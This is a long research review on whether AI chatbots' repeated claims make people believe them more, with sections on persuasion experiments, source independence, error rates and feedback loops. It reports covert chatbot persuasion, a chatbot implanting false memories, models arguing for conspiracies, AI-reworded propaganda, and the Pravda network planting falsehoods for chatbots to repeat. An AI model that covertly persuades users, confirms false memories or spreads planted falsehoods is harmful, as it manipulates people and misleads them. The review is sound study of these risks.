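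People may also challenge a chatbot less than they would a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some were led to think they were talking to an AI and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were persuaded more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. If users also let a chatbot's factual claims pass without objection, they are reading them much as participants in illusory truth studies read trivia, and repetition should have close to its usual effect.

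Trust in the source raises belief, but it may not change how much repetition adds. Bell and colleagues found that surrounding claims with advertising did not noticeably weaken the effect of repetition. But trust does leave less room for a gain, since a user who was fully convinced by the first answer could hardly believe the claim more.

On the referential theory, an explanation should make repetition more effective, because it links the claim to more of what the reader already has in memory. But it also gives the reader more to check. Someone who knows that iron is an element might not question the bare claim about spinach, but might notice an error when the chatbot explains how microwaves "break down" the iron.

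People might be more careful about an answer they plan to act on, because a mistake would matter more. Schmidt and Heck paid participants for correct answers in two of their experiments, and repetition still made people more likely to accept well-known falsehoods. However, a small payment gives people less reason to be careful than worry about their health does. Acting on an answer can also reveal a mistake if the result is noticeable, as when a cake collapses. People wouldn't notice a mistake about whether spinach has lost its iron, because they can't taste the difference.

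### Trust, arguments and repetition

Trust can lead people to accept an AI's answer even when its record gives them no reason to. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The students then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, GPT-4.5 was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about.

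Among the 123 students in the analysis, the assistant persuaded 95% of those it had always helped, 80% of those it had helped half the time, and 61% of those it had misled four times in a row. The researchers estimated that people this unsure would have changed their answer about 40% of the time by chance.

When people got no feedback, they did not accept an accurate assistant's answers more often than an inaccurate one's. They accepted 48% of the answers from an always-wrong assistant and 38% of those from an always-right one. Chatbot users are often in this position, since they tend to ask about things they don't know and may never learn whether the answer was right.

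Participants in these experiments interacted with the same assistant five times but discussed each question with it only once, so Jones and colleagues repeated the source but not the claim. Their results still help predict the effect of repeating a claim. People tended to rely on the assistant from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. When a chatbot repeats a claim, increased trust in the chatbot may therefore add little to belief in the claim.

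The arguments in an answer seem to matter more than their source. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, reports an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author. This differs from Tomaino's result, perhaps because people can't argue with a written message.

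In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of arguments more directly. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4, which tried to change their minds. The researchers then removed one feature of the conversation at a time to see which mattered.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
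|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 points |
| AI told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| People told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker, though the experiment could have missed differences of less than six or seven points. The conversations lowered belief more among people who trusted AI more, but across three experiments combined, they still lowered it by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI.

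The version without evidence is the closest of these to bare repetition. The AI still told people that the theory was false, and it added stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Together with any trust people had in the AI, these lowered belief by 3.8 points. Some of that drop may not have come from the AI's message, because belief also fell by 1.4 points in a second experiment among people who talked to an AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

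The second experiment, with 903 people, also replaced the conversation with a single message. That message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect, so the rest of the conversation, including anything the AI repeated, added about a fifth of the effect and possibly nothing. But these people began with an average belief of about 81 out of 100, and the whole exchange took place in one sitting. Repetition over several weeks could have a larger effect on belief in a claim the user has no opinion about.

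Studies of political persuasion find similar results for arguments, but a larger effect of conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with two OpenAI models changed opinions 41% and 52% more than a written message from the same model. A later series of experiments, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the amount of information matters, since coached human experts could match an AI's persuasiveness once it had to reply at human speed and in messages of human length.

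A chatbot's arguments can persuade people even when they are untrue. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were uncertain about them. The models could raise belief in the theories substantially as well as lower it.

A chatbot's second answer often contains arguments that the first did not, which makes the effect of repetition hard to measure. If a user believes a claim more after the second answer, the new arguments may be the reason.

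### An experiment that would isolate repetition

A researcher could separate repetition from the other two causes by holding the chatbot and its arguments constant and varying only how often each person gets a claim. Suppose each participant uses the same chatbot in three sessions, a week apart, for tasks such as planning meals. The researcher prepares 15 plausible but little-known claims. For each participant, the researcher randomly assigns five claims to all three sessions, five to the last session only, and five to none. A week after the last session, the participant rates the truth of all 15 claims in a mixed list.

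The claims from all three sessions come with the same reasons each time, though the wording can vary. Other claims fill the gaps in the first two sessions, so that people spend as much time with the chatbot and have as much chance to form an opinion of it whichever claims they drew. Both sets of claims appear in the last session because a claim seen only in the first would also be less recent. The effect of the extra repetitions is then

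average rating of claims seen three times − average rating of claims seen once.

Comparing claims seen once with claims never seen would not isolate the effect of repetition, because the difference also includes the effects of trust and arguments on the first reading. Those effects can persist through a long delay. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion that conversations with one model had produced remained a month later, without any further conversation.

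Repetition might also increase belief because people take a chatbot's consistency as evidence, as they might trust a witness who tells the same story three times. The researcher could test this by telling half of the participants that the chatbot draws on a stored answer, so hearing it again provides no new information. If repetition increased belief as much in this group as in the other, perceived consistency would be an unlikely cause.

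A second group would be needed to test whether repetition by a chatbot increases belief as much as repetition of a laboratory statement does. This group would see the same claims on the same schedule, but as bare statements with no chatbot or reasons. Researchers would then compare the two groups' gains in belief.

The first question would need far fewer participants than the second. When Hassan and Barber showed people trivia three times instead of once, the average rating rose by 0.24 points on a six-point scale. Suppose that a person's ratings vary by about 1.3 points from one claim to another. The difference between two averages of five ratings then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 1.3² / 5), or about 0.82. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.24 at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the researcher would need

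7.85 × (0.82 / 0.24)² ≈ 92 people.

If the chatbot's repetition raised belief only half as much as repeating bare statements does, the two groups' gains would differ by 0.12 points. Detecting that difference would take about 730 people in each group, and more if people differed much in how strongly repetition affects them.

No known study has used a design like this. Jones and colleagues say in their review of earlier work that no study had systematically examined even the broader question of how repeated interaction affects people's reliance on language models.

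### Eight weeks of covert argument

The largest relevant field experiment suggests that a chatbot changes few minds when it argues only when the topic comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

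Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two answers, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This looks like strong evidence that repetition is weak, but the experiment was not designed to test it. The chatbot argued only when the topic arose, and people may seldom mention an economic policy while asking for recipes or help with a letter. The average shift is

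share of people who met the arguments repeatedly × average shift among those people,

if the others did not change at all. Had everyone met the arguments repeatedly, the shift would have been 0.034 standard deviations per person. Had only a tenth done so, it would have been 0.34 among them, close to the average illusory truth effect in the laboratory. The same result could therefore mean that repetition did very little or that it was rare.

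The experiment also measured attitudes to a policy rather than belief in a particular claim. Its chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas a user who asks about spinach and iron usually has no position to defend.

The AI hypothesis as a whole, though, concerns the average over all users, which this experiment measured under fairly natural conditions. The invented spinach example gave an average shift of 0.08 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations of single ratings. The measured average of 0.034 is in the same range, even though this chatbot was trying to persuade people. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk of AI, because outside a study, chatbots can't make users stay in a persuasive conversation.

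### Four weeks of judging the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab had 67 people judge whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. In each of three sessions, two weeks apart, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

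The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But their unaided accuracy on new items after the conversations was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline from "before the study started", but the baseline was the unaided round at the end of the first session. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness may explain some of the larger decline, and the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI.

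The study can't show whether repetition made any item seem truer. In the second and third sessions, participants also judged two items from the previous session, but the researchers left these out of the analysis because they wanted to measure skill on unfamiliar news. Including them wouldn't have isolated the effect of repetition, because the chatbot had already argued about whether each item was real, and its arguments could have caused any difference.

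### False memories of a crime

An older experiment, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), tested memory instead of belief in general claims. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime, and some of them then answered questions, five of which were misleading. People who answered an AI chatbot's questions formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The chatbot group's number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

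The chatbot also confirmed people's wrong answers and elaborated on them, so people encountered the false detail more than once. But the repetition always came with confirmation from an interviewer who seemed to know what had happened. No group got the same suggestion more or fewer times, so the experiment can't show how much the repetition itself contributed.

### Could language models stand in for participants?

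Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate people. They could simulate the missing experiment quickly and cheaply, but the result would depend on which model they chose. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) asked four small models to act as social media users. Each model read five news feeds of four posts, and one statement appeared in every feed. The model then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. In separate runs, the models rated truth, importance, interest or sentiment, to show whether repetition affected truth ratings in particular or raised ratings in general.

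The table gives the average difference between repeated and new statements, from about 336,000 ratings.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings more than its other ratings, which Bouleimen and colleagues interpret as an illusory truth effect. Repetition raised all of Qwen's ratings, especially those for importance. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell, and GPT-5-nano showed no significant effect on truth. Larger models might behave differently, and researchers would need to run the experiment on people to find out which model resembles them.

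Simulations have other limits. The models gave almost identical ratings when the researchers reran the same feeds, even at a temperature of 1, so a thousand runs would not vary as a thousand participants would. The five feeds were also still in the models' input when they rated the statements, whereas a person may forget a claim within two months of reading it.

Even Gemma, which the researchers consider the closest to human behaviour, differed from people in an important way. They described the effect of repetition with a line, where r is a statement's average rating when new:

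rating when repeated = r + offset + tilt × (r − 4).

For Gemma's truth ratings at a temperature of 1, the offset was 0.868 and the tilt −0.365. A statement first rated 6 would gain about 0.1 points, and one first rated 2 would gain about 1.6. When Lacassagne and colleagues showed people obvious falsehoods five times, the ratings rose by the equivalent of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale. A researcher who relied on Gemma would conclude that repetition raises ratings most for the least plausible claims, although it raises people's ratings of those claims very little.

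## Can one model's repetition pass for agreement among many sources?

One model's repetition can probably pass for agreement among many sources, at least when nothing shows that the repetitions have the same origin. People often judge how widely others accept a claim by how familiar it feels, and they keep poor track of who said it. In some experiments people discount repetition by a single source, but those participants can see that the source is the same. Someone who hears a chatbot's claim from a friend and later reads it in an article usually can't tell that both came from the chatbot.

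### Three sources or three copies

Agreement is strong evidence when the sources are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely. Suppose the woman in the spinach example is undecided at first, so for her the odds that microwaving destroys iron are 1 to 1. Suppose also that a typical source would make this claim with a probability of 80% if it were true and 40% if it were false. Bayes' theorem then gives

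new odds = old odds × P(source makes the claim | true) / P(source makes the claim | false).

One source multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.4 = 2, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. Three independent sources multiply them by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises it to 89%.

If the second and third sources only copy the first, they repeat the claim whether or not it is true, so each multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 67%. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be 89% sure of the claim, although only the first source provides evidence for it.

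Many cases lie between these two. A journalist who repeats someone else's claim may check it first, in which case the article adds some evidence. Two companies' models provide more evidence than one model asked twice, but less than two independent sources of the same quality, because different models tend to make the same errors.

### One voice that sounds like many

A single person can make an opinion seem popular by repeating it. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, told 177 students about a discussion among five New Jersey homeowners. The students read one or three statements in favour of preserving open land, then estimated how many of the state's homeowners agreed.

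| Statements read | Estimated support among homeowners |
|---|---|
| One | 57% |
| Three, all from the same person | 66% |
| Three, from three people | 72% |

One person repeating a statement thus raised the estimates about three-fifths as much as three people did. Weaver and colleagues put the figure at 90% across their studies, but they seem to have compared the total estimates (66% is about nine-tenths of 72%) instead of the increases over the estimate after a single statement.

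The students might have reasoned that a speaker who keeps repeating an opinion knows that the group shares it. To rule this out, researchers in another experiment showed 305 students an email from a member of an invented Belgian political party. Some saw it printed three times because of what looked like a software glitch. They estimated that 44% of the party agreed with the writer, while those who saw it once estimated 38%. The difference remained among students who knew they had read identical copies.

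Prior knowledge of the group can prevent this. When Weaver and colleagues attributed a moderate view on abortion to a US Republican, repetition did not change students' estimates of the view's support in the party. When they attributed it to a member of the invented party, repetition raised the estimate from 43% to 63%.

The protection may not last. In a further experiment, 196 Princeton students read statements in favour of setting up professional schools, such as a law school, which most students there opposed. One student's repetition had no significant effect on estimates of support when participants answered immediately. When they answered after spending five minutes on an unrelated article, repetition raised the average estimate from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale. Weaver and colleagues conclude that people at first discount the familiarity and then forget where it came from. But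 statements from three different students also made almost no difference in the immediate test, so participants may have answered from what they knew about the campus rather than discounting one person's repetition.

These experiments mainly measured how popular an opinion seemed, and people can think an opinion is popular without sharing it. Pillai and Fazio also measured belief in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*. They showed people true news headlines next to photographs of strangers who had supposedly shared them. Some headlines appeared three times with the same person and the same wording. Others appeared in three different wordings, each with a different person. Among 227 people, truth ratings on a six-point scale averaged 3.64 for new headlines, 3.81 for those from one person and 3.82 for those from three. The upper end of the confidence interval is an advantage of about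 0.08 points for three people over one.

Participants also estimated what share of social media users would believe each headline. The average estimate was 56% for new headlines and 60% for repeated ones, whether one person or three had shared them. So repetition made the headlines seem more widely accepted, as in the experiments by Weaver and colleagues, but the number of people who shared them made no difference.

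Poor memory explains part of this. Although participants had been told to notice who shared each headline, they remembered an average of 1.84 sharers when there had been one and 2.11 when there had been three. They may also have thought that a stranger sharing a headline was little evidence that it was true. When asked why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5% mentioned that the sharers believed them or thought them accurate.

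An older study of advertising claims had similar results. Roggeveen and Johar, in *Perceived Source Variability Versus Familiarity*, showed 80 students testimonials for invented Australian products in two sessions, 20 minutes apart. Repeated claims scored 4.30 out of 7 when the same consumer made them both times and 4.29 when a different consumer made them each time. The students remembered an average of 1.36 sources for the claims from one consumer, so some of them misremembered one source as two.

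The number of sources may matter more for claims that people doubt. In another experiment, Roggeveen and Johar presented claims from one or three consumer groups. Implausible claims scored 4.19 out of 9 when new, 4.68 after three presentations by one group, and 5.24 after one presentation by each of three groups. Only the three-group score was significantly higher than the score for new claims. This is weak evidence, because the experiment had just 60 participants and used one-sided tests, which make significance easier to reach.

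### When people notice a shared source

People might be better at telling repetition from agreement among sources when they read several articles in a row and each one names its source. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave participants four articles on one side of a question and one on the other. The four articles either cited four different sources or all cited the same one. A comparison group read one article on each side. Each experiment had 240 participants, who rated their confidence in the majority's claim from 0 to 100. The table shows how much more confident the other groups were than the comparison group.

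| Topic | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy | +15 points | +13 points |
| A Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| A bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

For the two economic topics, four citations of one source raised confidence almost as much as four sources did. Participants in every condition recognised the cited sources well above chance, so inattention does not explain the result. They may have assumed that several writers would cite the same expert only if the expert was good. Yousif and colleagues tried to make this assumption less likely in the tax experiment by presenting the articles as students' work, but participants could still have thought that the students had picked the most convincing source.

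Yousif and colleagues repeated the experiment on Japan's economy, but first asked participants to compare the two kinds of agreement. Half said that articles with different sources were more believable. Among them, four sources raised confidence by 20 points and one source raised it by 14. The difference was not significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

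People did largely discount the single witness to the bear. They know that four reports of one sighting are still one sighting. It is less clear what a second economist would add to the first. The spinach claim is more like the economic questions, because most people don't know who measured the iron or how many laboratories would have to agree before they could rely on the claim.

People can also notice repetition when there is more of it. In Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues' *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants read up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. The favourable posts came from different news accounts, which cited either a new expert each time or the same expert throughout. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first four favourable posts. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts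 but levelled off among those who saw the same one. A second experiment, in which nearly all the posts opposed the crops, showed the same pattern. The two experiments included 132 and 146 people.

Even here, one expert's repeated opinion was as persuasive as several experts' opinions for the first few posts. The analysis also excluded people in the single-expert group who later said they had seen more than two expert names, so it mainly describes people who had noticed that the expert was the same.

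Connor Desai and colleagues review earlier studies, which had mixed results. In one, only 23% of participants consistently gave more weight to independent experts. In another, people did so only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. Some participants took frequent citation as a sign that an expert was especially credible.

### Reworded campaign messages

Identical wording can reveal a common source, and a language model can easily remove this clue by rewording each message. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording messages this way makes propaganda more effective. They started with CopyPasta, their term for messages that many accounts post word for word. The messages came from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and the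 other that elites had planned the COVID-19 pandemic.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each message ten times. They told it to keep the meaning, hashtags and approximate length, but change the order and as many words as possible. One original began "Remember the vaccine remains substantially more dangerous than the virus!" and one rewrite began "Heads up, the vaccine is more unsafe than the virus!" The researchers call the result AIPasta. Its vocabulary was 44% more varied than the copies', while its messages were only about 7% less similar in meaning.

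The researchers then randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to see reworded messages, verbatim copies or control posts. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts in each feed repeated the campaign's message. Participants answered questions immediately after each feed.

Reworded messages made the campaigns' broad false narratives seem more widely accepted, raising ratings of consensus by 1.7 points compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.2). Verbatim copies raised them by 1.2 points, which was not significant (−0.3 to 2.7). The difference between the two, about half a point, was also not significant. The experiment is therefore evidence that reworded repetition can create an impression of agreement, but not that rewording works better than copying.

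Neither kind of message significantly changed belief across all participants. Belief in the exact claims people had read rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale after reworded messages (−0.02 to 0.29) and by 0.01 after copies. The messages had no clear effect on belief in the broader narrative or in a related claim.

Reworded messages raised Republicans' belief in the exact claims by 0.30 points more than Democrats'. They also had a larger effect on how widely accepted people thought the narratives were among Republicans, and among those who knew less about the campaigns. Dash and colleagues had not planned these comparisons, though, and the result for belief was only just significant (p = 0.046).

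Participants recognized both verbatim and reworded messages as attempts to persuade them, rating each kind above 5 out of 6 on average for persuasive intent. Compared with the control group, verbatim copies made people less willing to share a post, while reworded messages had no significant effect.

The small effect on belief does not rule out a larger one elsewhere. Most participants already rejected the claims, so repetition had less room to increase belief. Unlike participants in most experiments on the illusory truth effect, they also did not judge repeated claims mixed with new ones. A chatbot's ordinary answers would also look less like propaganda. They vary in wording without anyone trying to disguise their origin, and most concern subjects users have no strong opinion about.

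### When nothing shows the common origin

Suppose the woman with low iron hears the spinach claim from her sister, reads it in a recipe article, and finds it again in a search summary. Her sister got it from a chatbot, the article's author used the same chatbot for research, and the same model wrote the summary. The sister says she "read it somewhere", and the article gives no source. Unlike participants in the experiments, who saw the same name, photograph or expert each time, the woman sees three apparently separate sources.

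If she counts them as three, her reasoning may be perfectly good. She lacks the fact that would change the answer. She could still allow for the possibility of a common origin. Let q be the probability she gives to all three having copied one source, and 1 − q the probability that they are independent. With the same figures as before, the odds that the claim is true become

[q × 0.8 + (1 − q) × 0.8³] / [q × 0.4 + (1 − q) × 0.4³].

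If she never considers copying, q is 0 and the probability is 89%. It falls to 85% when q is 0.1 and to 74% when q is 0.5. Suspecting copying lowers the probability because a false claim is much more likely to appear in three copies of one source (40%) than in three independent sources (about 6%).

None of the experiments above showed people the same AI claim through several routes, so we can only infer how they would respond. If people meet the claim in passing, not knowing that it came from one model may make little difference. Pillai and Fazio found that repetition raised belief equally whether it came from one person or three, so three encounters might have much the same effect even if the common source were obvious.

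The hidden origin should matter more when she is checking the claim, because she is then looking for agreement. She might search the web because she doubts her sister. If the summary repeats the same model's error, the search gives her another reason to believe it, in addition to any effect of familiarity.

Naming the model would help a reader only while she remembered that it was the source. Roggeveen and Johar describe an earlier experiment in which people rated statements as truer if they thought they had also come across them outside the laboratory. Someone who forgets that a claim came from a chatbot might likewise attribute it to a magazine or a doctor. But the experiment can't show that such mistakes raise belief, because people may also assume they have seen a statement elsewhere when it seems true.

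### AI answers as sources for later AI answers

A model's claim can also return to it, or to a later model, looking like independent evidence. Someone asks a chatbot about spinach and publishes an article that includes its answer. A chatbot that searches the web then finds the article and repeats the claim with a link. The next writer who asks can cite the article instead of the chatbot. This can happen as soon as a search engine lists the page. It can also happen more slowly through training, when a provider includes the page in a new model's training data.

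People produced this kind of circular support long before chatbots. Connor Desai and colleagues cite a study of 45 blogs that denied climate science, 80% of which relied on a single blog about polar bears. A reader could discover that by following the links, but can't do the same when an article contains an unacknowledged AI answer.

A simple calculation shows what the strength of the loop would depend on. Suppose that 40 web pages make the spinach claim, and that each page leads, through AI answers, to an average of R new pages that make it too. The first 40 pages then produce 40 × R more, which in turn produce 40 × R², and so on. If R is below 1, the total approaches

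40 / (1 − R).

With R at 0.2 there would eventually be 50 pages, and with R at 0.8 there would be 200. If R stayed at 1 or above, the number would keep growing. The extra pages would add no new measurements of the iron in spinach. A chatbot reads just a few search results, so one new page near the top could affect its answer more than a hundred that the search never returns. The number of pages is therefore only a rough guide to the effect on AI answers.

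None of the studies discussed here estimates R or follows a claim through the whole loop. They measure separate parts of it, such as how often different models make the same errors and how many people use ChatGPT to help them write. These figures show that the loop is possible, but not how many claims pass through it or how much it changes later answers.

AI-written text is hard to measure partly because it is hard to recognise. Dash and colleagues tried five automatic detectors on the election campaign's messages, and their average success rates for the copied and reworded versions were between 51% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer articles might be easier to classify than social media posts. Researchers could avoid having to recognise AI-written text by choosing false claims that appeared on no known web page before a model made them, and counting the pages and AI answers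 that repeat them.

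## Would repetition make people more right or more wrong?

Repetition by an AI model would probably make people slightly more right on average, because most of what current models say appears to be true. It would also make people more wrong about whatever a model keeps getting wrong. Repetition does not clearly increase belief in true statements more than in false ones. Ye and colleagues found an average effect size (g) of 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for other differences between the studies. The share of true statements in an experiment made no difference to the effect.

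### If nine claims in ten are true

Suppose a model repeats 100 claims, of which 90 are true. Before the repetition, 60% of users believe each true claim and 40% believe each false one. Repetition then adds 5 percentage points to belief in every claim.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users who believe a true claim | 60% | 65% |
| Users who believe a false claim | 40% | 45% |
| Correct judgements, averaged over all 100 claims | 60% | 64% |
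| Gap between belief in true and false claims | 20 points | 20 points |

Average accuracy rises by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points, while belief in the ten false claims rises by 5. Users are no better at telling true claims from false ones, because the gap between the two has not changed. They have just become readier to believe whatever the model repeats, and most of it happens to be true. If a share p of the repeated claims is true and each claim gains d points, average accuracy changes by

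d × (2p − 1),

which is positive whenever more than half of the repeated claims are true.

The gain may be smaller in practice because many true claims are already widely believed, so repetition can't raise belief in them much. If the 90 true claims gained only 1 point each and the false ones still gained 5, average accuracy would rise by 0.4 points. The average also weights all mistakes equally, although a wrong voting deadline can do more harm than a wrong river length.

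The result also depends on what people would have read otherwise. If 95 of every 100 claims repeated by their previous sources were true, those sources would have raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Switching to the model would then lower people's accuracy by half a point, even though they would still be more accurate than with no repetition at all.

### Why shared errors matter more than chance ones

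Two models can have the same error rate but very different effects on belief. Suppose the first always gives the same false answer to one question in ten and answers the rest correctly. The second has a 10% chance of a mistake on every question and picks each wrong answer at random from 1,000 possible falsehoods. Both models would score 90% on an ordinary accuracy test.

If users ask every question twice, the first model repeats a false claim for one question in ten. The second repeats a true answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), but the chance that it gives the same falsehood twice is only

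0.1 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. A random invention can still mislead the person who reads it, but the next answer will probably contradict it.

A chatbot's systematic error reaches nearly everyone who asks the question, including people who normally see little misinformation. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* cites a study of Twitter in 2016 that found 1% of users were exposed to 80% of the fake news. Someone who avoids dubious accounts may still ask a chatbot a question it gets wrong.

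Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, traces AI errors to causes including gaps and biases in training data, unreliable search results, and the way models generate text. Errors from the first two causes can affect many users in the same way. In February 2025, for example, Google's AI Overview presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers. Any user whose search led to that story could have received the same error. Shao also notes that models tend to be more reliable where experts strongly agree and good training data is plentiful.

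Search failures seem to cause most chatbot errors about the news. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 questions based on same-day BBC reports (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), over 70% of the 1,497 wrong answers arose because the chatbot found no sufficiently relevant page or relied on a related page with different facts. For example, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One chatbot found an English-language page that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%.

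The next person to ask would probably get the same page and the same wrong figure, though the study did not test this. All six chatbots did worst on the Hindi questions, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five services. If these errors recur, repetition would mislead Hindi speakers more often than English speakers.

Asking the same question many times is a better way to find systematic errors. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses chatbots' answers to 22 questions that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some errors recurred. Chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A user in Scotland could therefore get an English rule each time they asked.

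An older test found that ChatGPT systematically tended to call false claims true. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* reports that Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. Its accuracy was 76.5% in 2024 and 80% in 2025, but it recognised false hypotheses only 16.4% of the time. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters or more of the hypotheses were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have done about as well. ChatGPT also made chance errors, and for several hypotheses its ten answers split evenly. The researchers used the free versions of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-5 mini, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

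### How often are AI answers wrong?

Published error rates range from under 10% to more than a third, largely because the tests ask different questions and count different things as errors.

The best chatbots do well on clear factual questions. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, three of the six chatbots answered more than 93% of questions correctly when they could choose from a list of options. Accuracy was 11% to 13% lower when they had to write their own answers. It fell much further when a question contained a subtle mistake, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Stanford HAI reports that accuracy on these questions ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4.

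Google's AI Overviews correctly answered about 91% of difficult factual questions in early 2026, according to the AI company Oumi, which tested them for the New York Times. The technology news site The Decoder reports that an earlier round, in October 2025, found 85%. Google objected that people don't normally ask questions like these and that some of the reference answers were wrong. Oumi also found that the cited sources did not support about a third of the claims in the summaries. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) puts this share at nearly one in nine. Unsupported claims can still be true, so neither share is an error rate.

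*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) found that 12% of chatbot answers to practical questions about voting were inaccurate or outdated in English, and 18% in Spanish. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for the 2026 midterm elections. The researchers, at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, chose ten US states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than for the country as a whole. They asked each question only once per model and language, so the results can't separate systematic errors from chance ones.

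Another election test gives a much higher figure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. But a long answer has many chances to contain an error. If each answer made 20 claims and errors were independent, an error rate of just 2.2% per claim would be enough to put a mistake in 36% of answers:

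1 − 0.978²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The rate per claim matters more for the illusory truth effect, because people meet individual claims again, not whole answers.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC also counted whole answers in their joint study of AI answers about news. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers, including missing or misleading sources, and major accuracy problems in 20% (EBU, 2025). The EBU was still citing the study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but several of the newer tests suggest that accuracy on clear questions is now better than the study found.

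None of these tests measures the most important quantity for the AI hypothesis, the share of false claims among those a person sees more than once. If most errors are random, that share could be far below the published error rates. It could also be above them if models often get the most popular questions wrong.

### False claims planted for AI to repeat

Some groups try to create systematic errors by publishing false claims where AI systems will find them. The best-known example is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. In August 2025, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked ten chatbots whether Moldova's parliamentary leader had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The Decoder reports that six repeated the invented story as fact. Blocking the websites may not be enough. Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda sites in March 2025, but then cited the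 network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

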